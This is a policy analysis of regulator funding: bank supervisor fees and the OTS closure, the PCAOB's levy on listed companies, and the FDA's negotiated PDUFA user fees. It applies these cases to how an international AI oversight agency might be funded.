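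*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) addressed the link between funding and incentives in banking more directly, but it has not become part of the published evidence. Manela's *Working papers* lists it under "Not so working papers", separately from journal publications. A convincing test would need a change in fees unrelated to a bank's size or health. The OCC's January 2025 increase might have provided such a test, because it raised rates by 16% above $40 billion in assets and hardly at all below. But the OCC largely reversed it within nine months, while supervisory policy was changing for other reasons.

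Supervisors can also defer to banks that pay them no fees. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate its supervision. According to ProMarket, Beim described a culture of deference in which supervisors were slow to find problems and to follow them up forcefully. The Federal Reserve did not depend on examination fees, so the deference must have had another cause.

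### What changed when the OTS closed

Granja and Leuz compared thrifts that the OTS had supervised until its closure with commercial banks whose supervisor had not changed. After the OCC and the FDIC took over, the thrifts' provisions for future losses, bad loans and write-offs all rose by between 20% and 30% of their average levels, as would be expected if the OTS had been lenient. The new supervisors were also more likely to take formal action, and they made more demands about how thrifts checked borrowers and monitored collateral.

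After coming under stricter supervision, former OTS thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% relative to other banks in the same county and year. The increase came from thrifts with plenty of capital, while those with below-average capital cut back. The increase was also larger at thrifts that replaced directors or adopted formal risk models after the change. The extra lending did not lead to more bad loans, which suggests that better management had made the lending possible.

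The findings are less certain than those from the rotation. Thrifts specialised in mortgages, and the transfer came shortly after a mortgage crisis, so they might have changed anyway. The lending data cover only banks with more than $1 billion of assets and do not identify individual borrowers. The study addresses these problems by comparing similar banks, controlling for local house prices and excluding the largest lenders. The timing also supports the findings, because bad loans jumped immediately after the transfer and small business lending had not been rising unusually fast before it.

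The OCC charges the banks it supervises, while the FDIC does not charge for examinations, yet the increase in reported losses was similar at thrifts that moved to either agency. The fee-funded supervisor was about as tough a replacement as the other, so fee funding alone cannot have been the problem at the OTS. The problem also went beyond staff, since 674 OTS employees moved to the OCC and many of them, after retraining, worked under a stricter institution. The OCC had different policies, and many other institutions paid it fees, so losing a thrift mattered less to it.

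### Banks that switch for ordinary reasons

Countrywide seems to have switched charters to escape supervision, but many banks switch for other reasons. A bank may want to open branches in another state, save on fees or combine subsidiaries after a merger. Agarwal and colleagues found few charter changes among the banks in the rotation they studied, and no connection between those changes and whether a state or federal agency was in charge of examinations. One might expect a connection if harsh federal ratings were driving banks away.

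When the OTS was abolished, its thrifts were moved to new supervisors without being asked, which gave them a reason to look for alternatives. Granja and Leuz found that 39 of the 649 thrifts sent to the OCC had left it for the Federal Reserve or the FDIC by June 2012, and another 49 left over the following years, about 14% in total. They take this as a sign that banks saw little difference between the remaining supervisors. The great majority of these thrifts therefore accepted a stricter supervisor when the most lenient one was no longer available.

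However, Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that banks look for lenient supervisors, and they found that more new banks set up in states with relatively lenient departments. This does not prove that leniency attracted the banks, because a fast-growing state might both attract new banks and have an overstretched department. Most banks that switch are probably not seeking leniency, but a few large banks in trouble probably are, and their switches matter most to a supervisor's budget.

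### Growth, concentration and exit

A fee-funded supervisor might be lenient because it earns more when the whole industry grows, because one firm pays a large part of its budget, or because a firm might leave for another supervisor. These incentives depend on different things, though people often describe them all as paying for leniency. If the rate-first regulator in the earlier example collected its $100 million budget equally from 1,000 firms, it would lose $100,000 when one left, compared with $20 million if only five firms paid for it.

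| Effect of a strict decision | Loss with 1,000 payers | Loss with five payers |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's business shrinks by 5% | $5m | $5m |
| One firm's business shrinks by a quarter, with no gain for rivals | $25,000 | $5m |
| One firm becomes 10 percentage points more likely to leave | $10,000 on average | $2m on average |

When the whole industry shrinks, a regulator loses the same amount of fee income whether it has few payers or many. When a decision affects only one firm, however, the loss is 200 times larger for the regulator with few payers, so an ordinary ruling about one company also becomes a decision about the regulator's own budget.

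A 10% chance of losing a firm that pays a fifth of the budget costs $2 million on average, but the head of the agency faces a 10% chance of losing $20 million and having to dismiss staff. A cautious official may give that risk more weight than a certain loss of $2 million. With 1,000 payers, departures more or less balance out from year to year unless many firms leave together.

Of the three causes, industry growth has the least support in the banking evidence. State regulators were more lenient when local economies were doing badly, and the studies link this to concern for jobs and to weak training, not to the regulators' budgets. The OCC has repeatedly cut its fee rates when growth produced a surplus. Bank supervisors may still have a stake in growth, but nobody has shown that it made any of them lenient.

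There is better evidence that supervisors are more lenient when they rely on a few large banks for their fees, though most of it comes from one case. The OTS depended heavily on Washington Mutual and was slow to correct the bank's problems. State departments were also more lenient towards larger banks. In both cases, the largest payers were also important for other reasons, which could also explain the leniency. The OTS was lenient with IndyMac and BankUnited too, which shows that a supervisor can be lenient towards a bank without depending on it so heavily.

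The evidence is clearest that banks choose lenient supervisors. Countrywide left supervisors that had become stricter, and lenient states attracted more new banks. It remains unproven that supervisors lowered their standards for fear of losing banks and their fees. The closure of the OTS is consistent with that claim, since supervision became stricter when thrifts lost their most lenient supervisor. But the closure also replaced one set of policies with another, which could itself explain the stricter supervision.

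### An agency with a handful of payers

An AI agency funded by a few companies would have more concentrated income than any ordinary bank supervisor. With four equal payers, each would provide a quarter of the budget, comparable to the two failed thrifts' share of deposits under OTS supervision. The studies of bank examiners do not show how such an agency would behave, because they cover departments that supervise many small banks. If fees have even a slight effect in those departments, the effect could be much larger in an agency with four payers.

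A US bank can change supervisors without moving its business, because several agencies offer rival charters. An AI company could avoid an international agency's levy only if it could choose another agency or move its business somewhere the levy did not apply. If every important country took part and none offered a cheaper alternative, AI companies would lack most of the leverage that Countrywide had. The agency would still be under pressure from relying on a few companies for its funding, since any of them could shrink, fail or dispute its bill.

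The strongest result in the banking studies is that state examiners were most lenient when strictness threatened the local economy, and this has little to do with fees. A government that is home to a major AI company could have a similar reason to protect it from an international agency, regardless of who funded the agency.

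## US audit oversight: charging listed companies instead of audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies on US stock markets, gets most of its money from those firms' clients. US bank supervisors that charge fees, by contrast, collect them from the banks they examine. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, two years after the audit profession refused to pay its previous overseer for reviews of the largest firms. The new arrangement ended the firms' power to withhold money, but the government can still cut the board's budget and replace its members.

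### The overseer that could not make anyone pay

An audit is an outside accountant's check of a company's financial statements. The company pays for it, so independence rules try to keep auditors from having other stakes in their clients, such as shares. From 1977 the profession largely regulated itself. Audit firms reviewed each other's work every three years, and a five-member Public Oversight Board (POB) oversaw the reviews. The board wrote in its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) that its power to set its own budget and choose its own members assured its independence. The firms funded the board through dues to a section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body.

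In December 1999 the SEC asked the POB to check whether firms were obeying the independence rules, after finding violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the five largest. The POB planned special reviews of the eight largest firms. On May 3, 2000, an AICPA official replied that his section would not authorise payment of any invoice that included charges for the reviews until the section and the POB had decided that they would take place and all parties had agreed on a work plan (Brumbeloe 2000).

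The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, called the letter "a significant setback to self-regulation." Brumbeloe told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that he had meant to suspend the work until everyone agreed on its scope, not to threaten its funding. The letter partly supports him, because the refusal was conditional. But the condition gave the firms a veto over an investigation of their own conduct. The firms disagreed about using it. Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008) quotes PwC's chief executive offering to pay his firm's share and urging the others to do the same. PwC had already been investigated, so it had less to lose than its rivals.

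SEC staff then negotiated a more limited programme with the firms, and the SEC (2000) told the POB that it had done so in light of the decision to cut off funding. The POB reported a "singular lack of progress" over the next 21 months and never managed to carry out the reviews. It disbanded in May 2002. The immediate reason was that the SEC and the profession had discussed a replacement without consulting it, but the POB also listed the refusal to pay as a cause.

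The POB had no stake in the growth of auditing, because it set its budget first and growth brought it no extra money. But setting its own budget was of little use when the firms funding it could refuse to pay. About 1,200 firms paid dues, and although each may have had little leverage alone, one committee acted for all of them.

### How section 109 divides the bill

Enron, a large energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after using misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In March 2002 the Public Oversight Board (POB) gave the Senate Banking Committee its plan for a new regulator, which Congress would fund through fees on public companies so that the accounting profession could not withhold money "as it did in May of 2000." Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July with almost no opposition. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2002) said the act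 would end the profession's self-regulation.

Section 109 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, funds the PCAOB in five steps:

1. The PCAOB draws up a budget for the coming year.
2. The SEC decides whether to approve it.
3. The PCAOB subtracts the registration and annual fees that audit firms paid the year before. The remainder sets the limit for a levy called the accounting support fee.
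4. It divides the levy between listed companies and, since a 2010 amendment, brokers, who pay in proportion to their capital.
5. Each listed company pays according to its share of total market value.

The SEC is involved in the PCAOB's budget months before it votes on it. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB sent the SEC an outlook for 2026 in March 2025, received guidance and then submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC responded in November. The PCAOB adopted the budget on December 19, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026.

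If F is the listed companies' part of the levy, m is one company's average market value over the previous calendar year and M is the total for all paying companies, then:

company's fee = F × m / M

According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies worth $75 million or less generally pay no levy. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and just a tenth of their value counts toward the levy. Funds' audits are simpler, and many of the companies they invest in already pay it.

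The 2026 levy was $306 million, with listed companies owing $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. A company with 0.1% of total market value would owe $280,300. The table shows how that bill would change with share prices if the budget stayed the same.

| Change in share prices | Company's share of the total | Company's fee |
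|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | $280,300 |
| Every company's price doubles | 0.10% | $280,300 |
| Only this company's price doubles | 0.20% | $560,000 |
| Every other company's price doubles | 0.05% | $140,200 |

The PCAOB's funding is budget-first, so a rising stock market lowers the rate and leaves the PCAOB's income unchanged. This matters in auditing because false accounts can inflate share prices. If Congress had fixed the rate instead, the PCAOB would have lost income whenever it exposed a fraud and the company's shares fell.

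The PCAOB enforces payment through auditors, who generally may not give a clean opinion on a client's accounts while the client has an overdue fee. Firms that had blocked their previous overseer's funding in 2000 therefore had to help collect the PCAOB's fees. Several audit firms objected when the PCAOB proposed this rule, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2003). They wanted the PCAOB only to report late payers to the SEC. The PCAOB answered that the SEC had limited resources and might not pursue them.

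### The case for charging clients, and the objection

Charging audit clients also spreads the cost among far more payers. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reports that the first bills went to more than 8,500 companies. The 1,000 largest owed 87% of the total, an average of less than 0.1% each, and nearly two-thirds of the companies owed $1,000 or less. Four firms audit most large American companies, so a levy on audit revenue would have made the PCAOB depend mainly on those four for its funding.

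Even a very large client has little leverage over the PCAOB's budget. A company with 5% of total market value would have owed about $14 million in 2026. If it had left the US stock market before the PCAOB calculated the bills, the other companies' fees would have risen by about 5.3% and the PCAOB would have collected the same total.

A fair objection is that companies have a stake in how strictly the PCAOB treats their auditors. Managers who want to report flattering profits may prefer a lenient auditor, and even honest companies may dislike paying for the extra work that strict inspections cause. Two days before Brumbeloe's letter, the Financial Executives Institute, which represented companies' finance chiefs, had sided with the largest audit firms and demanded that the SEC stop looking into past breaches of the independence rules.

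The objection is stronger as a warning about lobbying over auditing rules than about funding. Companies must pay the levy by law, and few would gain much from a smaller one. Cutting the listed companies' total bill by $10 million would save the company in the example $10,000, less than a tenth of what an equal cut to the NRC's reactor programme would save each reactor. A company of that size probably pays its auditor many times its PCAOB fee, so it has more reason to lobby for lighter auditing rules than for a smaller PCAOB.

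Audit firms could raise their prices if the PCAOB charged them, and companies can bargain harder over the price of an audit when they are the ones charged. Shareholders probably bear much of the cost in either case. Charging companies therefore changes who could interfere with the PCAOB's funding more than it changes who ultimately pays.

### Was the new board tougher?

The PCAOB has much stronger powers than the POB had. It employs its own inspectors and can fine firms, bar individual auditors and revoke a firm's registration, whereas the POB relied on firms to review each other. The POB's last charter initially capped its funding at $5.2 million. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, about 70 times as much before adjusting for inflation, though the PCAOB does far more of the work itself.

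PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates show that inspectors were willing to criticise a large share of the work they reviewed. They do not apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose many of the audits based on risk.

Research suggests that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. It found that auditors whose countries allowed PCAOB inspections gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors whose countries did not. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after PCAOB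 oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that PCAOB reports revealed less about differences in quality between audit firms than the old peer reviews had. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. None of this research can isolate the effect of charging listed companies, because the new funding began at the same time as full-time inspectors and legal powers were introduced.

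The penalty record is a better test of what funding can explain, because the same basic funding law has applied throughout. The figures below come from Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* and cover cases about how audits were performed.

| Year | Cases | Cases against US firms or auditors | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 11 | $1.5m |
| 2021 | 18 | 12 | $1.1m |
| 2022 | 29 | 14 | $10.5m |
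| 2023 | 37 | 19 | $19.7m |
| 2024 | 40 | 23 | $35.5m |
| 2025 | 33 | 16 | $17.6m |

Erica Williams chaired the PCAOB from January 2022 to July 2025. During her tenure, the board imposed $83 million in penalties in these cases, compared with about $25 million in the previous two decades. The penalties go to accounting scholarships, so the increase did not enlarge the board's budget.

Some of the increase came from unusual cases. One firm's $25 million penalty made up most of the 2024 total, and foreign firms and auditors accounted for more than 90% of the penalties in 2025. The PCAOB gained access to audits by Chinese firms in 2022, which gave it new cases to bring. But cases against Americans also doubled between 2020 and 2024, so this access does not explain the whole increase.

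After Williams left, the PCAOB finished only five of these cases in 2025, and they brought in less than 2% of the year's penalties. The number of cases is weak evidence of a retreat, because there were nine in the second half of 2025 and only ten in the second half of 2024. The fall in penalties is stronger evidence. Client funding allowed the PCAOB to be tough, but its leaders seem to have decided how tough to be.

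### Political control after 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill. The PCAOB's source of funding played no part in its survival.

The SEC approved a PCAOB budget for 2026 that was 9.4% smaller than the 2025 budget. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the chair's salary fell by 52%, other board members' salaries fell by 42%, and planned staff numbers fell from 864 to 817. The levy fell by nearly a fifth. The PCAOB's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 12% less than in 2025, but it still needs the SEC's approval.

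Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, justified close control of the PCAOB's budget partly on behalf of the companies that fund it. *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (Auditor Liability Bulletin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the levy "functions as a tax on public companies." He has a point, since the companies cannot refuse to pay and do not elect the board. But with thousands of companies paying, none has much reason to defend the regulator's budget, and the investors the regulator protects are even more dispersed.

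Under Section 109, the levy is not public money, yet the White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to it. The PCAOB had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 and $20.6 million in 2026. The cuts mostly delay spending, since the PCAOB could use the 2025 amount in 2026, but they show that collecting money directly from companies does not exempt a budget from federal fiscal policy.

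The SEC also controls who runs the PCAOB. The POB had proposed that only a two-thirds vote of the new board could remove one of its members. Congress instead let the SEC remove members, but only for serious misconduct, and the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. In 2026 the SEC installed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, Logothetis is a retired auditor from EY, one of the four largest firms, and new administrations have replaced members before. The POB's last chairman had also once been a partner at an audit firm, Arthur Andersen. A former auditor may understand the work better than an outsider, but charging the clients does not keep people from the audit firms out of the regulator's leadership.

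The new leaders soon proposed lighter rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a plan to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB was preparing in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. But it has not abandoned enforcement. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes five new investigative units, though it is too early to know how many cases they will bring.

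### Who the payers would be in AI

Businesses that buy AI services are the closest equivalent to audit clients. If an agency with a $100 million budget charged them as unevenly as the PCAOB's first bills did, the 1,000 largest would pay an average of $87,000 each. Four equal developers funding the same budget would pay $25 million each. Charging businesses instead would prevent any developer from threatening the agency's budget. But business users want cheap and capable models, so they might join developers in opposing a decision to delay one. They also have less reason than audit clients to accept the charge, because an audit protects the paying company's own shareholders, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never used it.

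Cloud companies already measure and bill for computing, which would make a levy on their customers easy to collect. But many of those customers use the computing for payroll or video, not AI, and would pay for oversight of something they do not do. A levy limited to AI computing would fall heavily on the developers that rent it, recreating the concentration that charging customers was supposed to avoid. Developers with their own data centres would pay nothing unless the levy covered them separately.

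Like the fee under section 109, a charge on investors would be divided according to company value. It would be harder to calculate for private companies, whose shares have no daily market price. Investors have some interest in good oversight because they could lose heavily if an accident destroyed a developer's value, but they would also gain from rapid growth. A few large funds and technology companies might also own enough of the industry that much of the charge would fall on them.

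Any of these levies would need a way to enforce payment. Listed companies need an audit every year, so the PCAOB can use the auditor's signature to enforce its bills. For AI, governments could forbid developers to serve business customers that haven't paid their fees. Developers would then have to check payment, and customers could avoid the check by downloading a model and running it themselves.

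## The US Food and Drug Administration: fees renegotiated with the companies that pay them

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and fees from drug companies cover about three-quarters of the cost of that work. The FDA's power to charge these fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, whereas the law behind the PCAOB's levy has no expiry date. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return, including how quickly it will review new drugs. The FDA gains almost nothing from approving any particular drug, so companies have a better opportunity to influence the FDA through these negotiations than through the fees themselves.

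### From 7% to 77% of the cost

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, mainly to shorten reviews that delayed companies' sales and patients' access to drugs. Congress has renewed the act six times. The current version, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027.

Fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77% of the $1.76 billion total, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. The table shows what the FDA collected in each period, before adjusting for inflation.

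| Fiscal years | Fees collected |
|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | $329m |
| 1998–2002 | $680m |
| 2003–2007 | $1,436m |
| 2008–2012 | $2,849m |
| 2013–2017 | $4,102m |
| 2018–2022 | $5,255m |
| 2023–2025 (three years) | $4,062m |

To keep fees from replacing taxpayers' money, Congress lets the FDA spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review. The minimum is what it spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the minimum was $287.6 million, and the FDA spent $399 million from appropriations. The minimum rises with inflation but not with the size of the programme, so fees have paid for most of the expansion.

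The same shift has occurred across the agency, which also charges makers of generic drugs, medical devices and tobacco. Fees grew by 32% between 2021 and 2026 and appropriations by 4%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Fees now make up just over half of the FDA's budget.

### How the FDA calculates the fees

Each renewal sets a starting amount and a formula for adjusting it. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the calculation for the year that ended in September 2026.

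| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base carried over from 2025 | $1,434.4m |
| Inflation (5.03%) | $72.2m |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | $4.0m |
| Increased workload | $0 |
| New posts agreed at the last renewal | $4.9m |
| Adjustment to reserves | $0 |
| Other costs of projects agreed at the last renewal | $40.6m |
| Total to collect | $1,556.0m |

Application fees have to raise 20% of the total. The FDA divided that share by the 66.5 full-fee applications it expected, which gave a fee of $4.68 million for a drug that needs clinical data and half as much for one that doesn't. Annual fees on approved products raise the other 80%. Split across the 2,815 products subject to the fee, that came to $442,213 each, though a company pays for at most five products under a single approval.

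The FDA's fee system is budget-first funding, with fees based on the number of applications and products. A company owes the same annual fee for a drug with $10 billion in sales as for one with $10 million, so the FDA collects no more when sales rise.

The inflation adjustment creates a different incentive. Almost two-thirds of its weight is given to growth in the FDA's own pay and benefits per employee, which averaged 5.4% a year in the latest calculation. When the FDA pays its staff more, it can recover some of the cost from drug companies in later years, whether or not the industry has grown.

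### A small reward for more drug development

The formula links the FDA's income to the industry's activity through its workload step. The FDA forecasts how many applications, trials and meetings it will have to handle, and estimates how many staff it would need. Managers then judge whether the agency could use the extra money that year, and the FDA converts the posts left after this review into dollars.

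The adjustments have been small, totaling about 2.6% of the 2026 base. According to the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*, they added $11.7 million in 2023, $23.9 million in 2024, $1.5 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. Each addition becomes part of the next year's base, so a busy year raises fees for the rest of the five-year period.

For 2026 the FDA's main drug centre expected 127 new applications, up from 115 in 2024, and 7% more drugs in active development. The agency still decided it could pay for any additional staff from the fees it already expected. Hiring may have limited the centre more than money did, because by the end of fiscal 2025 it had filled only one of the four posts created by that year's adjustment.

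The last renewal raised the FDA's income much more than the industry's growth has. It provided for 352 new posts and added $111 million to the base over five years, three times as much as workload adjustments have added so far. It also allowed the FDA to collect about $229 million over the same period for the other costs of agreed projects. An official who wants a larger FDA should therefore care more about the next negotiation than about the number of drugs in development.

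Collections can differ from the target. In 2023, application fees brought in $160 million instead of the intended $262 million because far fewer companies than expected submitted applications that required a fee. The FDA keeps a reserve to cover such gaps. If the reserve holds less than 10 weeks of spending, the FDA must raise the next year's fees, and if it holds more than 14 weeks, the FDA must lower them. FINRA's board, by contrast, can choose how much of a surplus to return.

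The rule seems to have held fees down recently. The FDA expected its fee collections to rise by 7% in 2026 while its fee-funded payroll fell by 6%, so it predicted it would have to cut fees for 2027. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that application fees then fell by 1.7% and annual product fees by 5.7%, although the base had grown by almost 6%.

### What one approval is worth to the FDA

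A company pays the application fee when it submits a drug for review, and the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the company can then resubmit the application without paying again. A rejection can therefore lead to a second review that brings in no additional fee. However, the FDA pools its fees, so the reviewers' pay doesn't depend on that application.

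Once a drug is approved, its company owes an annual product fee equal to about 0.03% of what the FDA collects. The FDA gains less than this from the approval, because it counts the new product when it next sets the rate, which slightly lowers everyone else's fee. In 2025 about 43% of applications, measured in full-fee equivalents, carried no application fee, mostly because they were for rare diseases or came from small companies.

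The fees are also spread fairly widely across companies. A company with 100 fee-paying products would pay about 3% of the total. It could not threaten the FDA's budget the way Washington Mutual could threaten the Office of Thrift Supervision's, and it could not switch to another regulator and still sell medicines in the United States.

### Money in exchange for deadlines

In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet performance goals, such as finishing its reviews within a set time. It negotiates these goals with the companies whose products it reviews, whereas the NRC's new licensing deadlines came from the White House. The FDA records the goals in a commitment letter, and the Congressional Research Service says that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

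These agreements have grown with the fees. The letter for the current period is 71 pages long, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII’s Big Commitments*. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* describes commitments on procedures and processing as well as reviews, so companies have a say in how the FDA organises much of its work.

The review goals only cover how long the FDA takes, so a rejection on time meets them as well as an approval does. They can still affect the decision, because reviewers who have unresolved doubts at the deadline must approve the drug, reject it or miss the goal. Rejecting a useful drug delays treatment and angers its maker, while missing too many goals gives the industry a grievance to raise at the next renewal.

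The terms also determine what work the fees can fund. At first the FDA could spend them only on reviewing applications, so they paid for faster decisions but not for finding out whether approved drugs were harming people. Renewals between 1997 and 2007 extended the fees to earlier drug development and to monitoring safety after approval.

### Faster reviews and drug safety

Reviews have become much faster since 1992. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that they averaged more than 29 months when the act passed, and that the median approval now takes 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one. There is little reason to doubt so large a fall, even though the Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees and it compares an average with a median.

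Something similar happened later with generic drugs. Their makers paid no such fees until 2012, and a backlog of applications built up. The FDA then promised to take a first action on 90% of the backlog within five years in exchange for fees, and it reached 98%. In both cases the FDA got more money, more staff and new goals at the same time, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which of them mattered most.

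The best-known evidence of harm comes from Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), who found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers may have rushed to finish. Or difficult applications may take longer, so that the drugs still under review near the deadline were riskier to begin with. In that case, some of these problems would have occurred without any deadline.

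The economist Mary Olson studied review speed more generally and linked faster reviews to more reports of serious adverse reactions. Many drugs that get fast reviews treat serious illnesses, though, so frailer patients may explain part of this link. Even if speed causes some harm, it can be worthwhile, because delay harms patients who would have benefited from a drug. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the benefits of earlier access under the act exceeded the harm from unsafe drugs.

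This evidence does not isolate the effect of the agency's funding source. The drugs approved just before a deadline and those approved earlier went through the same fee-funded agency, so its funding source cannot explain the difference between them. The estimate of net benefits measures the value of faster access, and patients would have gained as much if taxes had paid for it.

If Congress replaced the $1.36 billion of fees the FDA spent in 2025 with an appropriation but kept the staff and the deadlines, reviewers would face the same pressure as each deadline approached. If Congress kept the fees but dropped the deadlines, that pressure would ease, though reviews might slow down again. Hiring more reviewers would make any given deadline less risky, whoever paid their salaries. But the source of the money affects who gets to propose the deadlines, and therefore which risks the FDA accepts.

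### Negotiating the 2027 renewal

The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists the agency's meetings on the next agreement, which would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032. Between early November 2025 and January 9, 2026, the FDA and the industry met 57 times, mostly in small groups on subjects such as finance, manufacturing and safety. In the same period the FDA held three meetings with patients, consumer advocates and other outsiders.

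FDA (2026) minutes of a March session on reviews before approval list seven industry negotiators from two trade associations, BIO and PhRMA, some of whom worked for Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer. Other FDA minutes record the two sides proposing and accepting changes to the wording of the commitment letter. Consumer groups had a much weaker position. When they met the agency on April 20, it gave them an overview of an agreement it had already drafted (FDA, 2026). They raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

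The industry has a good claim to be consulted, because companies know where reviews get stuck and are paying for the improvements. But the talks went beyond review procedures. In December 2025 the industry made a counterproposal to the FDA's plans for monitoring the safety of medicines after approval, and the two sides discussed how much money should go to Sentinel, the main monitoring system. The industry may have had sensible objections to the cost, but companies were still negotiating how closely the FDA would monitor products they already sell.

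The government also brought its own aims to the negotiations. As part of President Trump's "America First" agenda, the FDA had considered a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in humans overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that by April the industry had moved the FDA towards a $2 million fee reduction for companies that run those trials in the United States. The reduction would serve a similar goal, but other companies would have to pay more because the FDA must still raise its full total.

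The FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August 2026. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first such deal in thirty years to be shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring than the one before, so renewals don't always enlarge the agency. The letter would let the FDA extend a review deadline once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If deadlines do cause rushed approvals, this could help, because the FDA could give reviewers with doubts more time.

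Other proposals could put pressure on the decision itself. Under one, an outside assessor would examine how the FDA handles the first round of review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this and complains that the FDA initially rejects too many applications that it later approves. Many of these rejections result from manufacturing problems, which the FDA and companies could solve by meeting earlier, without lowering any standard. But if the FDA came to treat a high rate of first-round approvals as a goal, a rejection would count against the agency even if it was issued on time.

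### Influence through renewal

The remaining steps are mostly formal. According to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, the FDA must consider public comments and then send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027. In RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a senior official predicts that the November elections will not affect the renewal.

If Congress missed the September deadline, the FDA would lose its power to collect most of the money for drug review. At the end of fiscal 2025, its available reserve could cover about eleven and a half weeks of fee-funded spending. The FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as earlier deadlines approached, according to BIO (2026). This risk gives the agency's leaders a strong reason to reach an agreement that the industry will support in Congress.

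The companies could not easily use a lapse as a threat, because without reviewers their new drugs would wait longer for approval. That is why both the Chamber and BIO want an early renewal. The audit firms that refused to pay the Public Oversight Board in 2000 had far less to lose by stopping its work. Drug companies instead have leverage over the terms of a renewal that both sides want. BIO (2026) describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator" of the new agreement, a role that no patient group has.

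Comparing the FDA's fee income with its decisions on individual drugs would not reveal this kind of influence. A reviewer can be indifferent to the fees and still work to a deadline that the industry helped to write, using a monitoring system whose budget the industry helped to set. The influence also does not depend on the industry growing, since the FDA would need its fees renewed just as much if the number of new drugs were falling.

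## International bodies whose income depends on the activity they oversee

Drug companies negotiate their fees with the FDA, but Congress has to pass the agreement into law. An international body has no legislature above it. Its member states approve its budget, and some of them own, sponsor or host the firms it oversees.

The International Seabed Authority expects to fund itself eventually from mining revenue, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is already funded by applicants' fees. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) divides its costs among states mainly by the size of their merchant fleets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pays for nuclear inspections from assessed contributions, which member states must pay under an agreed scale. Only the Seabed Authority and WIPO stand to gain income when the activity grows. At all four bodies, the founding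 mandate and member states' interests explain more of the apparent bias than the funding does.

### The Seabed Authority's two sources of money

The Seabed Authority governs mining on the seabed beyond national waters, which covers about half of the Earth's surface. It has to organise this mining for the benefit of humankind and protect the marine environment from its effects. Nobody has yet mined there commercially, and the Authority's contracts with companies and state bodies cover only exploration.

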